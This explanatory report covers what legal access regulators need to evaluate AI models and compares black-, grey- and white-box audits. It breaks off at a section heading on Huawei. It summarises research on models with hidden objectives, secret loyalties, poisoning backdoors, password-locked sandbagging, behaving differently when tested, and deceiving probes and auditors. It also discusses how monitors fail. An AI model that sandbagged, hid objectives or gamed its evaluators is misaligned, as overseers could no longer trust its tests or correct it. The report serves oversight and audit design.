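# Regulator access to AI models for independent evaluation: what a legal right of access needs in order to work

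## What a regulator can be given access to

Regulator access to AI models lets a public authority examine a model directly instead of relying on the developer's reports. Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google test their models before release and publish some of the results, but a government cannot check those results from the publications alone. Several governments therefore run their own tests, some by agreement with developers and some under a legal power.

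Access to a model can mean an ordinary chatbot account or a copy of the file that the chatbot runs on. A request for information, which is a formal demand for documents or answers, differs from both because it gives the regulator only the developer's account of the model and nothing to test.

### The parts of an AI system

A chatbot or coding assistant consists of a model and the software and text around it. The model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which the developer sets by training. A program repeatedly feeds the model text, compares its predictions with what actually came next, and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. Later rounds of training make the model follow instructions but refuse some of them. Whoever holds the weights can run the model, alter it and measure what happens inside it, so inspectors and thieves alike would want the weights more than any other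 part of the system.

Training data indicates what a model may have learned. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of dual-use material, such as biology that can be used for both medicine and weapons. An evaluator who knows how much of this material got past the developer's filters can decide where to focus her tests.

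Other parts belong more to the product than to the model. The system prompt is a set of instructions that the developer places before each conversation. An evaluator who can read it can better judge whether a model that fails to answer a dangerous question lacks the knowledge or is following an instruction. Tools let the model search the web or run programs, and "scaffolding" is the software that keeps it working through a long task. The same model can score much higher with better scaffolding. Safety filters are usually separate, smaller models that screen inputs and outputs, and their thresholds and error rates show where they have gaps.

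A regulator can also be given a company's records. Logs and incident reports show what a model did in actual use, which a test can only estimate. With the results and transcripts of internal tests, an outsider can see whether a low score reflects a real limit of the model or a poor test. Companies may share much less. Charnock and colleagues mention that OpenAI gave METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, only an assurance that METR's findings did not contradict its own. Evaluators may also need information that is not in the technology itself, such as how a company makes its decisions about design, testing and release, according to *Facilitate Appropriate Access to AI Systems For Evaluation* (2024) from NTIA, the US agency that advises the president on telecommunications.

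### Source code and weights

Regulators who have inspected ordinary software will tend to ask for the source code, the text that programmers write. This makes sense for ordinary software because if, for example, a lift must not move while its doors are open, some line of the program enforces that rule, and a patient reader can find and check it.

With an AI model the same request brings in something else. Write the model as a function $y = f(x;\theta)$, where $x$ is the input, $y$ the output and $\theta$ the weights. Training repeats a step of roughly this form:

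$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\nabla_\theta L(\theta; D)$$

Here $D$ is a batch of training data, $L$ measures the model's error on it, and $\eta$ sets the size of the step. The source code contains $f$, the update rule, and the definition of $L$. It does not contain the final value of $\theta$, which the model's behaviour depends on. The same code run on different data produces a different model, and further training can remove a model's refusals without any change to the code.

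Someone has to run a model to learn what its weights do. An inspector can't learn this by reading the weights, just as they can't by reading the code, because the weights are billions of numbers, and the tendency to refuse a request or a skill in chemistry is generally spread over many of them.

Training code can reveal which behaviours the developer rewarded. Serving code, which runs the model for users, can show which customers get which version and whether every request passes through the safety filters. An inspector with the code, the data and enough computing power could in principle train the model again, though for the largest models this would take a lot of resources. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), a paper on AI auditing, ranks kinds of access by how close they bring an auditor to rebuilding the system from scratch, "putting resource constraints aside".

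The distinction between source code and weights matters for the wording of laws, because a demand limited to source code would not give the regulator the weights, $\theta$. The EU's AI Act, as reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*, lets the European Commission request access "through APIs or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". An API, or application programming interface, lets a customer's software send inputs to a model on the developer's servers. The Act's phrase does not name weights, but the later implementing regulation, published on EUR-Lex, lists source code and model weights separately.

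### Three depths of access to the model

Evaluators describe access to the model itself by how far they can see inside.

Evaluators with black-box access see only a model's outputs. They send prompts and read the answers, sometimes along with the chain of thought, the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. Black-box access can still go well beyond what a customer gets. Charnock and colleagues include the use of a "helpful-only" version of the model, which has not been trained to refuse requests, and the ability to switch off the safety filters. An evaluator without these tests the model and its safeguards together, and may mistake a refusal for an inability.

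Grey-box access gives an evaluator partial access to a model's internals. She can fine-tune the model, which means training it a little further on data she chooses, to see whether this brings out an ability it does not otherwise display. She can also read log-probabilities, which are the logarithms of the probabilities the model assigned to each possible next word or word-piece. Suppose a model picks the harmful option in a multiple-choice question 1% of the time. An evaluator who samples 100 answers has a 37% chance of never seeing it, since $0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$. If the answer is a single letter, she can get the 1% figure from the log-probabilities with one query. The gain is smaller for long free-form answers, because a harmful answer can be worded in countless ways.

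White-box access is full access to a model's internals. Evaluators can read and change activations, the intermediate values the model computes on the way to an answer. They can compute gradients, which show how the output would shift if an input or an internal value changed slightly, and use them to search for weaknesses methodically, whereas a black-box tester has to guess at prompts. They can also fine-tune the model with their own loss function, which lets them decide what counts as an error. Charnock and colleagues cite experiments in which such methods uncovered behaviour that prompting had missed.

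A developer can give a regulator white-box access without handing over a copy of the weights. It can keep them on its own servers and return activations and gradients through an interface, or let evaluators work on its premises. Either arrangement reduces the risk of theft but does not remove it, because even log-probabilities can help a skilled outsider work out a model's size and architecture.

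Definitions of white-box access differ on whether it includes source code. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* includes it, along with the weights and the training procedure but usually not the training data. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) puts code in a separate category, "outside-the-box" access, with documentation, data and the findings of internal tests. A statute that grants "white-box access" without defining it would leave unclear whether the regulator is entitled to source code.

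### Levels that combine model, information and time

Charnock and colleagues distinguish three things an evaluator can have too little of: access to the model, information about it, and time. They combine these in three access levels, each of which includes everything in the level before it.

| | AL1 | AL2 adds | AL3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model access | Black-box: queries, helpful-only version, versions saved during training, chains of thought, filters on or off | Grey-box: fine-tuning on the evaluator's data, control of sampling, log-probabilities, filter responses | White-box: full activations and gradients, fine-tuning with a custom loss, direct access to filters |
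| Information | System prompt, topics in and excluded from the training data, design and performance of filters, brief assertions about internal tests | Configuration of tools and data access, detailed methods of internal tests | Breakdown of the datasets, full internal reports and transcripts, filter thresholds, staff access rules |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
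| Might suit | Minor updates, low-risk models | Significant jumps in capability | Step changes, or releases that hang on the result |

The three aspects interact. Extensive documentation is of little use to an evaluator who has only a week to read it. Log-probabilities can partly make up for limited time, because the evaluator then needs fewer samples to get a usable result. But one aspect cannot replace another. For example, even an evaluator with the complete training data would find it very hard to detect a backdoor (a hidden trigger that switches a model's behaviour) by prompting.

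The authors consider AL2 "clearly within reach" for the leading companies. They knew of no case in which outside evaluators had tried the white-box access of AL3 on a closed commercial model, but they worked from public reports, so private arrangements may have gone further. Those who tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025 had about a week, which is less time than even AL1 provides.

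The scheme also describes outside evaluators, most of whom work with the developer's consent. RUSI (2026), a British defence and security think tank, explicitly excludes government regulators from its own classification of access. A regulator can use the vocabulary, but the judgement of what is reasonable to ask for is based on what companies have so far been willing to give.

### "Appropriate" access and the 20 days

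The three levels are an interpretation of an EU code of practice. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Code is a voluntary tool, prepared by independent experts and published on 10 July 2025, that developers can use to show they comply with the AI Act. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed it. xAI has signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta is not listed as a signatory.

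*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) commits signatories to giving evaluation teams "adequate access", which includes "as appropriate" activations, gradients, raw model outputs, chains of thought and the model version with the fewest safeguards. Its glossary defines "appropriate" as "suitable and necessary to achieve the intended purpose" of assessing or reducing risk, whether through best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. Charnock and colleagues match their access levels AL1, AL2 and AL3 to best practice, the state of the art and more innovative approaches, respectively.

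That reading is fair but probably lenient. The definition depends on purpose, and the three phrases are ways of serving that purpose. A developer that offered AL1 and pointed to best practice would also have to address the Code's first recital, under which appropriate measures will often require at least the state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. The Code's list also includes the activations and gradients that Charnock and colleagues reserve for AL3, which they place beyond the state of the art. They acknowledge that the Code leaves room for disagreement and that best practice may not be enough to comply.

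The 20 days in the table are closer to a norm than a requirement, although Charnock and colleagues at one point call them a requirement. Under the Code, teams get time to design, debug, run and analyse their tests, as appropriate to the risk and the method. The Code gives at least 20 business days as an example of what is appropriate "for most systemic risks and model evaluation methods". A developer that allows only a week would have to explain why, but would not have broken a fixed minimum. The example covers the developer's internal teams, and a separate appendix extends the same resources to independent external evaluators. Signatories may do without external evaluators if the model is similarly safe to an earlier one, or if an early search finds nobody qualified.

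Under Samwald and colleagues' chapter, the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, gets a report rather than direct access to a model. The report describes the access that evaluators had and includes at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, with more on request.

### Four sources of access

How a regulator comes by its access affects what it can do when a developer says no.

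Under legal compulsion, the authority decides what it needs and the developer must provide it, within the limits of the statute. The EU has this kind of power.

A voluntary agreement lasts as long as both sides want it. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that OpenAI offered the Commission access to its GPT-5.5 Cyber model in May 2026. The Commission had met Anthropic four or five times about its Mythos model without getting a similar offer, although Britain's AI Security Institute had already tested the model. The Commission's spokesman would not say whether it had asked for access to Mythos.

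Under access by contract, the developer engages an outside evaluator, and the regulator sees the findings second-hand. Much then depends on who the evaluator is and on the terms of the contract. The AI Office is developing a system for scoring evaluators' qualifications and independence, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, a workshop report of October 2026. The terms are less settled, and in November 2026 the Commission's *Call for participants* invited experts to propose what access to give embedded evaluators (outsiders with employee-like access over an extended period) and on what grounds a developer might delay publication of their findings.

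If a model's weights are published, a regulator with the hardware and staff can download the model, fine-tune it and compute its gradients without anyone's permission. The developer cannot take back the copy. The download does not normally include the training data, the logs, or the filters and system prompt of the developer's own service. The regulator also gets this copy after release, too late for its tests to affect the decision to publish.

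## Experiments that compare limited and deep access

Researchers measure what deeper access adds by planting a flaw in a model and asking people, or other AI models, to find it with different sets of tools. They know what they planted, so they can tell when an audit has failed, which nobody can do with a commercial model whose flaws are unknown. But a planted flaw may be easier or harder to find than one that arises in ordinary training.

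### The hidden-objective experiment

The central experiment comes from *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), by Samuel Marks and colleagues. During training, developers often use a second model, called a reward model, to score a chatbot's answers. Reward models make mistakes, and a chatbot can learn to exploit those mistakes. Marks and colleagues taught a language model about a set of reward model mistakes, trained it to exploit some of them, and then trained it not to admit this when questioned. Four teams that did not know about this hidden objective had to work out what was wrong with the model.

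Three of the four teams succeeded, all with access to the model's weights and training data. The fourth, which could only query the model through an API, failed. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) cites this result as evidence about access. The successful teams used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations down into features that a person can label. They also searched the training data and tried prompts designed to bring out the behaviour.

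This experiment is weaker evidence for white-box access than it looks. The interface-only team lacked both the training data and the weights, so it is unclear which of the two it needed. With only four teams, the result could also be due to chance. If access made no difference and one team was going to fail anyway, through less skill or a poor first guess, there was a one-in-four chance that it would be the interface-only team. Every team examined a model that did have a hidden objective, so the experiment could not measure how often the same methods would raise a false alarm about a harmless model.

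There is some reason to think the training data mattered a lot. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, trained models of three sizes to encourage users towards extreme acts, such as political violence, that would benefit one particular politician. The models did this in about 70% of test conversations that met the right conditions and almost never in others. Five interface methods found nothing in any of the models when the auditors did not know who the politician was, even if they knew what kind of conversation triggered the behaviour. When auditors had the politician's name, the best method worked in 17% of attempts.

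Lamerton and Roger then took random samples of 100 training conversations and had another model rate how worrying each one was. This did pick out planted examples even when they made up only about 3% of the data, though with more false alarms than when they were more common. The comparison leaves out activations and gradients, but it suggests that a regulator with a right to the weights but not the training data could lack the more useful of the two.

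I would not expect spot checks to work as well on a real training set, however.

 

In work cited in the same paper, about 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models of up to 13 billion parameters. The training set for such a model contains millions of documents, so a random sample of 100 would almost certainly miss the poisoned ones, and an inspector would have to screen the whole set.

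### Where interface methods did better

Later experiments with more models have mostly not favoured internal methods. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained models to use a secret while denying that they had one. The secret was a code word, an encoded instruction or the user's gender, and another model had to guess it. The most effective methods did not need access to the models' internals. One was prefilling, in which the auditor writes the opening words of the model's answer ("My secret is:") and the model finishes the sentence. Another, from Marks and colleagues, makes the model write the user's next message instead of its own, since training to keep a secret may only affect what the model writes as the assistant. These methods succeeded more than 90% of the time for two of the three kinds of secret.

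Internal methods usually improved on plain questioning, but by less. Cywiński and colleagues explain that a model can refuse a direct question without drawing on the secret, so its activations may contain little information about it. They also report that in an earlier draft, internal methods had looked unrealistically good on the code-word models because the training data contained little besides the secret, which left an unusually strong trace in the activations. The advantage disappeared when they mixed unrelated conversations into the training data.

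*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is the largest comparison. It used 56 models built for the study, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and could submit ten guesses per run. It identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat, and in 51.6% to 58.0% with the three best tools. All three used a helper model to write many varied prompts for a method that works through the model's interface. No tool that used the model's internals did as well overall. One such tool, meant to steer the model towards honesty, lowered the success rate to 22.3% because the steered model often reported faults it did not have.

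Internal tools did help with some models. In one group, the agent found a bias against AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with sparse autoencoders, which pointed it towards questions about policy. But with two of the interface tools, it found the bias in 15 of 16. On the models that were hardest to audit, no tool of either kind improved results by more than about two percentage points.

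The strength of this evidence against white-box access depends on who is doing the auditing. The agent, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, often failed to use good evidence. For example, when sparse autoencoders revealed features related to competitive programming in a model that cheated on programming tests, the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. A skilled human team might have done better. The audited models also acquired their behaviours through brief, narrow training, which Sheshadri and colleagues think may make them easier to audit than models in which a problem develops more diffusely.

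In these experiments, auditors using "interface methods" could also write part of the model's answer, make the model continue a user's message, or remove the chat format altogether. A regulator whose right of access covered only the public product could not count on being able to do any of this.

### Changing the model instead of reading it

The evidence for deeper access is much stronger when evaluators alter the model. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, tested "unlearning", which is training meant to remove dangerous knowledge from a model. They used eight unlearning methods to make 65 versions of a small open model, Llama 3 8B, each trained to remove knowledge of biology that could help someone make weapons. They then tried to recover the knowledge with five kinds of prompt-based attack and six that changed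 the model's weights or activations.

The unlearning method that scored best reduced the model's accuracy on the biology questions from 70% to 26%, about what guessing would give. The best prompt-based attack raised this only to 28%, so an evaluator with interface access would have concluded that the knowledge was gone. The best attack that altered the model brought accuracy back to 66%.

Fine-tuning matched or beat the best prompt-based attack on 64 of the 65 versions, and on 60 when compared with a separate set of prompt-based attacks that Britain's AI Security Institute had kept private. It used at most 128 examples and 16 training steps, and for six of the eight methods a single step recovered more than 25 percentage points. A model is unlikely to learn a subject from so little training, so most of the knowledge was probably still in the weights.

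What the 66% means for a regulator depends on how the developer releases the model. If the weights are public, anyone can do the same fine-tuning, so the figure directly measures the risk. If users can only send prompts, the figure is closer to a cautious upper estimate of what a better prompt might extract. All 65 versions also come from one small model, and larger models may behave differently.

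Fine-tuning also did best in an experiment on sandbagging, which is when a model performs below its real ability on a test. Researchers from the AI Security Institute, the research organisation FAR.AI and Anthropic ran the experiment, reported in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025). One team prepared five models. Two were trained to underperform unless the prompt contained a password, and three were harmless but had odd habits that might look suspicious. A second team had to tell the two kinds apart.

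The second team had 160 person-hours and was not allowed to train the models. It classified one of the five correctly, missed one of the sandbagging models, and wrongly labelled all three harmless ones as sandbagging. Reading transcripts and trying different prompts failed because the first team had trained its models to imitate the answers of a weaker model. The second team also had probes, which are small classifiers meant to detect signs of deception in a model's activations. The probes correctly flagged one sandbagging model, but they also reacted to harmless habits such as double negatives.

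The team then got another 80 person-hours and permission to fine-tune. Fine-tuning on a single correct worked answer from the test restored the full performance of both sandbagging models. The team still classified only two of the five models correctly, because training sometimes improved the harmless models too. But a regulator who wants to know how capable a model is can fine-tune it and use the higher score, whether or not it was sandbagging.

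However, training on other tasks did not work, so the regulator needs a correct answer to the kind of question she is testing, which may be hard to obtain for weapons research. Taylor and colleagues also warn that a model locked with a password may be easier to unlock than one that underperforms for another reason.

On this evidence, a regulator seeking deeper access should ask first for fine-tuning, which a developer can offer through an interface.

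### How many queries a rare behaviour needs

Evaluators who rely on outputs also face a statistical limit. If a behaviour occurs with probability $p$ on each query, and the queries are independent, the chance of missing it in $n$ queries is $(1-p)^n$. For a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, an evaluator needs

$$(1-p)^n \le 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}.$$

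The approximation works because $\ln 0.05$ is about $-3$ and $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$ when $p$ is small. For a behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 queries, the approximation gives about 30,000 queries.

By the same formula, an evaluator who sees no failures in $n$ queries can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about $3/n$. A thousand queries without a failure are compatible with a rate of 0.3%, which would be 300,000 failures a day for a service with 100 million daily queries.

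A program can easily send 30,000 queries if the developer allows it. Charnock and colleagues note that the limits on commercial accounts may stop evaluators from collecting enough answers for a statistically significant result. The larger problem is that $p$ depends on which prompts the evaluator sends. Suppose a model misbehaves in 70% of conversations that meet some condition, and one test conversation in 10,000 meets it. Then $p$ is 0.00007, and the evaluator needs about 43,000 conversations. If she knows the condition and can reproduce it, she needs only three. If none of her prompts meet it, sending more of them won't help. Information about training can therefore help more than a larger testing budget.

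Log-probabilities reduce the cost when the answer she is looking for is short and known in advance, as with the multiple-choice letter described earlier. They also give the exact probability of a longer answer $y$ to a prompt $x$, if she can write that answer down:

$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(y_t \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1})$$

Here $y_t$ is the $t$-th word or word-piece of the answer, and $T$ is the number of them. The probability of a *behaviour* is the sum of this quantity over every answer that would count as an instance of it. Nobody can list every answer that "gives useful advice on making a weapon", so she has to sample instead. She also has to sample when a model reasons before it answers, because the probability of the final letter depends on the reasoning, and she must average over many samples of it. Log-probabilities don't help her choose which prompt to try. They can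 also mislead her. In the sandbagging experiment, training models to copy a weaker model's probabilities made them harder to catch from outputs.

### Models that recognise a test

The calculation above assumes that a model behaves the same way in a test as in ordinary use. Taylor and colleagues cite research in which leading models detected signs that they were being evaluated and behaved differently as a result. Suppose a model misbehaves once in 1,000 ordinary queries, but recognises 99% of test prompts as tests and behaves well on those. Its failure rate in testing is then 1 in 100,000, and the evaluator needs about 300,000 queries instead of 3,000. If the model recognises every test prompt, the results give no information about its behaviour in ordinary use.

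More realistic prompts and logs of actual use help. Evaluators can also inspect the model's internals, because a model that responds differently in a test than in real use must have some internal difference that causes this. They can train a probe to detect that difference, but it is much less certain that the probe will work on a model or situation it was not trained on.

Goyal and colleagues measured how much deeper access helps in detecting lies. They trained probes on four open models that had been told to deceive, and scored the probes by how often they ranked a lie as more suspicious than an honest answer, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Access to activations helped a good deal. Probes trained on 100 conversations with one layer of activations scored 0.92, slightly better than the 0.90 of probes trained on 3,000 conversations without activations. More layers added almost nothing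 on average. With full access and all the data, the probes scored 0.99 on the kind of lie they had been trained on. On other kinds of lie the average fell to 0.67, and for one kind it was close to chance on two of the models. More training data often lowered the scores on these other kinds, probably because the probes had learned to detect features of the training situation, such as the instruction to lie, instead of lying in general.

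A regulator would be in a harder position because it would not know in advance what kind of deception to look for. A positive probe result is a good reason to investigate further, but a negative one is poor evidence that the model is honest. Taylor and colleagues' investigators also found probe results hard to interpret and validate, which would matter to a regulator that has to defend its decision in court.

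### Does interface access suffice?

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, by Stephen Casper and colleagues, argued in early 2024 that a rigorous audit requires more than querying a model and observing its outputs. At the time, as far as was publicly known, developers gave outside auditors of leading models little more than query access and summary documents. Google had told the EU in 2021 that there would always be better ways to check an AI system than direct access to source code, such as testing its inputs and outputs.

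Casper and colleagues replied that queries can reveal a failure in a model, but no finite number of them can rule failures out without further assumptions. A developer who knows the tests can also train the model to pass them without fixing the underlying flaw. As evidence that access to gradients helps, they pointed out that researchers had developed several of the most effective attacks on closed models such as GPT-4 by using full access to open models, then transferring the attacks. They also argued that evaluators should be able to fine-tune models and have access to training data. Understanding how a model computes its answers might one day provide evidence that a failure is absent, although they acknowledged that nobody could yet do this for large models.

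Their point about fine-tuning and their case for access to training data have held up well. The hopes for interpretability have held up less well in the comparisons so far. One reservation is that Marks, who is also a co-author of *AuditBench*, the sandbagging study and the study of secret knowledge, works at Anthropic, and a developer has an interest in whether interface access is enough. But all three groups have released their models, so others can check the results.

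The best argument for interface testing is that regulators usually need to know about a model's outputs, such as whether a user can get instructions for a weapon out of a product, whether the safeguards withstand a determined attacker, or whether the model treats two groups of applicants differently. A tester who gets the instructions has proved that the product can supply them, and a transcript is easier to explain to a judge than a pattern of activations. She can answer many such questions without seeing any internals if she has a version of the model that does not refuse, the ability to switch filters off and prefill responses, log-probabilities, and tens of thousands of queries.

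Goyal and colleagues' results support this for fairness. In experiments with 1,650 small classifiers, they used probes to estimate the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups. More queries reduced the error considerably when the probe was large enough to use them, while access to internals barely helped. This makes sense, since the gap is a property of the outputs.

Bias is harder to detect when the chosen test cases do not bring it out. *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026) changed a concept inside the model instead of in the prompt, and often found substantial bias where the usual input-output test showed little. A different input-output test confirmed the bias. A better input-output test could therefore have found it without internal access, but the internal method showed that one was needed.

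Interface testing is therefore better than deeper access for finding out what users can get from a product and for measuring differences in its outputs, provided that the regulator has the privileged interface described above. It is not enough to determine whether a developer has removed a dangerous ability or only suppressed it, or whether a model is underperforming, because both questions require fine-tuning. It also cannot show where a behaviour came from, because that requires the training data.

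Limited access can also fail when the regulator cannot trust the developer to return the model's real answers. Goyal and colleagues simulated a developer who secretly returns the model's answer to a different input. Probes given only the final yes-or-no prediction did no better than chance, however many queries they used, but they improved when given more of the model's internal values. The experiment used small classifiers. A developer might also fake the internal values, though faking many consistent layers is harder than changing one answer.

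Neither limited nor deep access yet allows a regulator to determine whether a model has a hidden objective that nobody has thought to look for. A regulator with the weights, the training data and a good team has a better chance of finding one, but still cannot certify that there is none if the team finds nothing.

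## Two earlier inspections of source code: Toyota and Huawei

Public bodies arranged inspections of commercial source code well before anyone asked for access to AI models. In two such cases, the inspectors saw the code but could not say that it was safe. In the United States, the road-safety regulator brought in NASA engineers to examine the software that controls the throttle in Toyota cars. In Britain, a centre with its own security-cleared staff has inspected the code in Huawei's telecommunications equipment since 2010.

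### NASA's four months with Toyota's code

In an older car, a cable runs from the accelerator pedal to the throttle, the valve that lets air into the engine. In the 2002 Camry, Toyota replaced the cable with sensors, a computer and a small motor. In 2009 and 2010, many Toyota drivers complained of unintended acceleration. The company recalled nearly eight million vehicles in the United States because pedals could stick or catch on a floor mat. Members of Congress suspected the electronics as well. In February 2010 they asked the regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), to investigate, according to its parent department, the U.S. Department of Transportation.

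NHTSA needed outside help to investigate Toyota. Critics had faulted the agency for lacking technical expertise, and it recruited nine experts from NASA, according to CNNMoney's *NASA to aid regulators in Toyota probe* (2010). The head of NHTSA testified that NASA would help with computer-controlled electronics, electromagnetic interference and software integrity. Ray LaHood, the transportation secretary, also asked his department's inspector general whether NHTSA's defects office had enough staff and expertise to assess the complaints, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *Dual Investigations of Unintended Acceleration Launched* (2010).

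Thirty NASA engineers, some full-time and some part-time, worked on the study, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NASA report likely to show no significant electronic defects in Toyota vehicles*. The department expected to spend about $3 million on this study and a parallel one by the National Academy of Sciences, including buying cars whose owners had complained. The NASA report was due on 31 August 2010 and came out in February 2011.

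NASA's software work ran from mid-April to mid-August 2010. An appendix to its report, *National Highway Traffic Safety Administration Toyota Unintended Acceleration Investigation*, describes the conditions. NASA's engineers worked in an office that Toyota controlled in Torrance, California, and later also at a law firm in San Jose. They agreed not to take source code or design documents away. Toyota supplied computers to NASA's specification, and NASA encrypted its own tools and intermediate results because they were stored on those computers. The comments in the code were in Japanese. The team met Toyota's engineers at four scheduled times a day, and each evening those engineers sent new questions to colleagues in Japan, who worked on them while it was night in California. NASA's team made more than 100 formal requests, and Toyota flew in throttle, cruise-control and brake specialists,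 mostly for a week or two at a time. Inspectors with the same files but no access to Toyota's staff would have learned much less.

The code for the 2005 Camry came to more than 280,000 lines, according to the main report, NASA's *Technical Support to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration* (2011). The team relied heavily on automated tools. Coverity, CodeSonar and Uno search source code for known kinds of mistake without running it. Warnings from such tools overlap very little, so the team used several. Another tool, Spin, checks a program's logic. An engineer writes a simplified model of one part of the program, such as the part that reads the pedal sensor, and states a rule that it must never break. Spin then works through the sequences of events the model allows, looking for one that breaks the rule.

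The team also built simulations of the throttle and cruise control and compared them with test benches and real cars. Another tool calculated the longest time a task could take. Toyota regarded the details of its processor as a trade secret, so NASA had to use the closest standard chip and allow for an error of about 20%.

NASA's engineers found no software fault that would open the throttle wide by itself. They did find a partial short circuit in one accelerator pedal, caused by a "tin whisker", a fine crystal that grows out of tin plating. In theory, a second fault of a very specific kind could then have made the car accelerate, but warranty records showed no sign of this happening on the road. The software often broke Toyota's own coding rules. In three places, a function could call itself through other functions, which can exhaust memory and makes most automatic checking ineffective.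 NASA traced one of these loops and left others unanalysed.

NASA's engineers wrote that no reasonable amount of analysis or testing could prove such a system free of errors, and that the absence of proof against it "does not vindicate the system". When the department published the results, LaHood announced, "There is no electronic-based cause for unintended high-speed acceleration in Toyotas." That was a much stronger claim than NASA had made, and a politician could just as easily make the same kind of claim about an AI model in which testers had found no faults.

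NHTSA had other grounds for closing the case. Complaints had not risen consistently as Toyota introduced electronic throttles, but they did rise with publicity. Many drivers also said that their brakes had failed as the car accelerated, and NASA found no electrical path by which the throttle system could disable the brakes. *The Safety Promise and Challenge of Automotive Electronics* (2012), from the National Academies' Transportation Research Board, found the closure justified by NHTSA's own investigations, the complaints, data from crash recorders and NASA's work taken together.

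The committee was less happy with the regulator's expertise. According to Claims Journal (2012), it called NHTSA's inability to convincingly address public concerns about automotive electronics "troubling". The committee's chair, Louis Lanzerotti, thought it unrealistic to expect the agency to employ every kind of specialist, and suggested a standing advisory committee. The committee also asked whether the evidence against the electronics had warranted such a detailed study. It expected that NHTSA would increasingly need to know when to suspect electronics and what to look for.

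A regulator that has access but lacks expertise must bring in outside experts, and it needs some expertise of its own to use them well. NHTSA was lucky that NASA, another federal agency, employed engineers who knew safety-critical software. NHTSA still had to decide what to ask them and how much weight to give their answer. Outside experts on a deadline also have to rely on the company for some facts, and a later review disputed several of the facts in NASA's report.

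### The Bookout review

In October 2013 an Oklahoma jury decided *Bookout v. Toyota*, a case about the crash of a 2005 Camry. Michael Barr, one of the plaintiffs' two software experts, had spent more than 20 months reviewing Toyota's source code and had written an 800-page report. He worked in one of five cubicles in a room the size of a hotel room, according to Safety Research & Strategies (2013), a firm critical of the NASA study. Guards made sure nobody wore a belt or watch or carried paper in or out.

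Barr concluded that a software failure had caused the crash. The engine software consisted of many tasks that took turns on the processor. One, which he called Task X, set the throttle angle and ran the cruise control. He argued that corrupted memory could stop this task and leave the car without proper control of its throttle. According to a safety engineer's summary of the testimony, *Automobile Safety-Critical Kit (Bookout v. Toyota Motor transcript)*, and Dunn's *Toyota's killer firmware*, his findings contradicted NASA's on several points.

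| | NASA | Barr |
|---|---|---|
| Time with the code | About 4 months | More than 20 months |
| Memory that detects and corrects errors | Present | Absent |
| Duplicate copies of critical data | Kept for throttle variables | Missing in some cases |
| Share of the stack in use | 41%, from Toyota's analysis | 94% |
| Software as a cause | None found, but not ruled out | Caused the crash |

The stack is a block of memory, 4,096 bytes in this car, where a program keeps track of unfinished work. If it overflows, the program overwrites adjacent data. Toyota had used a tool that calculated maximum stack use as 1,688 bytes, or 41%, but the tool's manual warned that it could not handle functions that call themselves. NASA's appendix gives both the figure and the warning.

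In an account reproduced in the Center for Auto Safety's *An Update on Toyota and Unintended Acceleration* (2013), Barr wrote that his team had found the defect NASA had failed to find, and that NASA had therefore not cleared the software. The jury sided with him and awarded $1.5 million in compensation for each victim.

An article in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2016) disputes the Task X explanation on technical grounds. Its author relied on the trial materials, and discloses that several car makers have since hired his company. Defenders of NASA's finding can also argue, as the National Academies' committee did before the trial, that a throttle fault does not explain the immediate and complete loss of braking that many drivers had reported. This argument has little force against Barr's account of this particular crash, because the car left 150 feet of skid marks. Koopman (2014),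 the plaintiffs' other software expert, took them as a sign that the driver was braking against an open throttle.

Barr's evidence that the software had more defects than NASA knew about is stronger than his evidence that those defects caused the crash. According to NASA, the car kept no record of a processor restart, and investigators could not recover what the software had been doing before an incident. Barr was also working for one side in a lawsuit. Outsiders can do little to settle the matter, because Barr did not expect anyone to find his full report outside the court system, and NASA disguised function names in its appendix to protect Toyota's secrets. Safety Research & Strategies (2011) had already complained that NHTSA made it extremely difficult for independent experts to work out how the two agencies reached their conclusions.

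Two qualified reviewers read the same company's code and disagreed about basic facts, such as whether the memory could correct its own errors. This is worrying for a regulator, because a finding of "no fault" may depend on a specification that nobody checked against the hardware.

### Britain's Huawei centre

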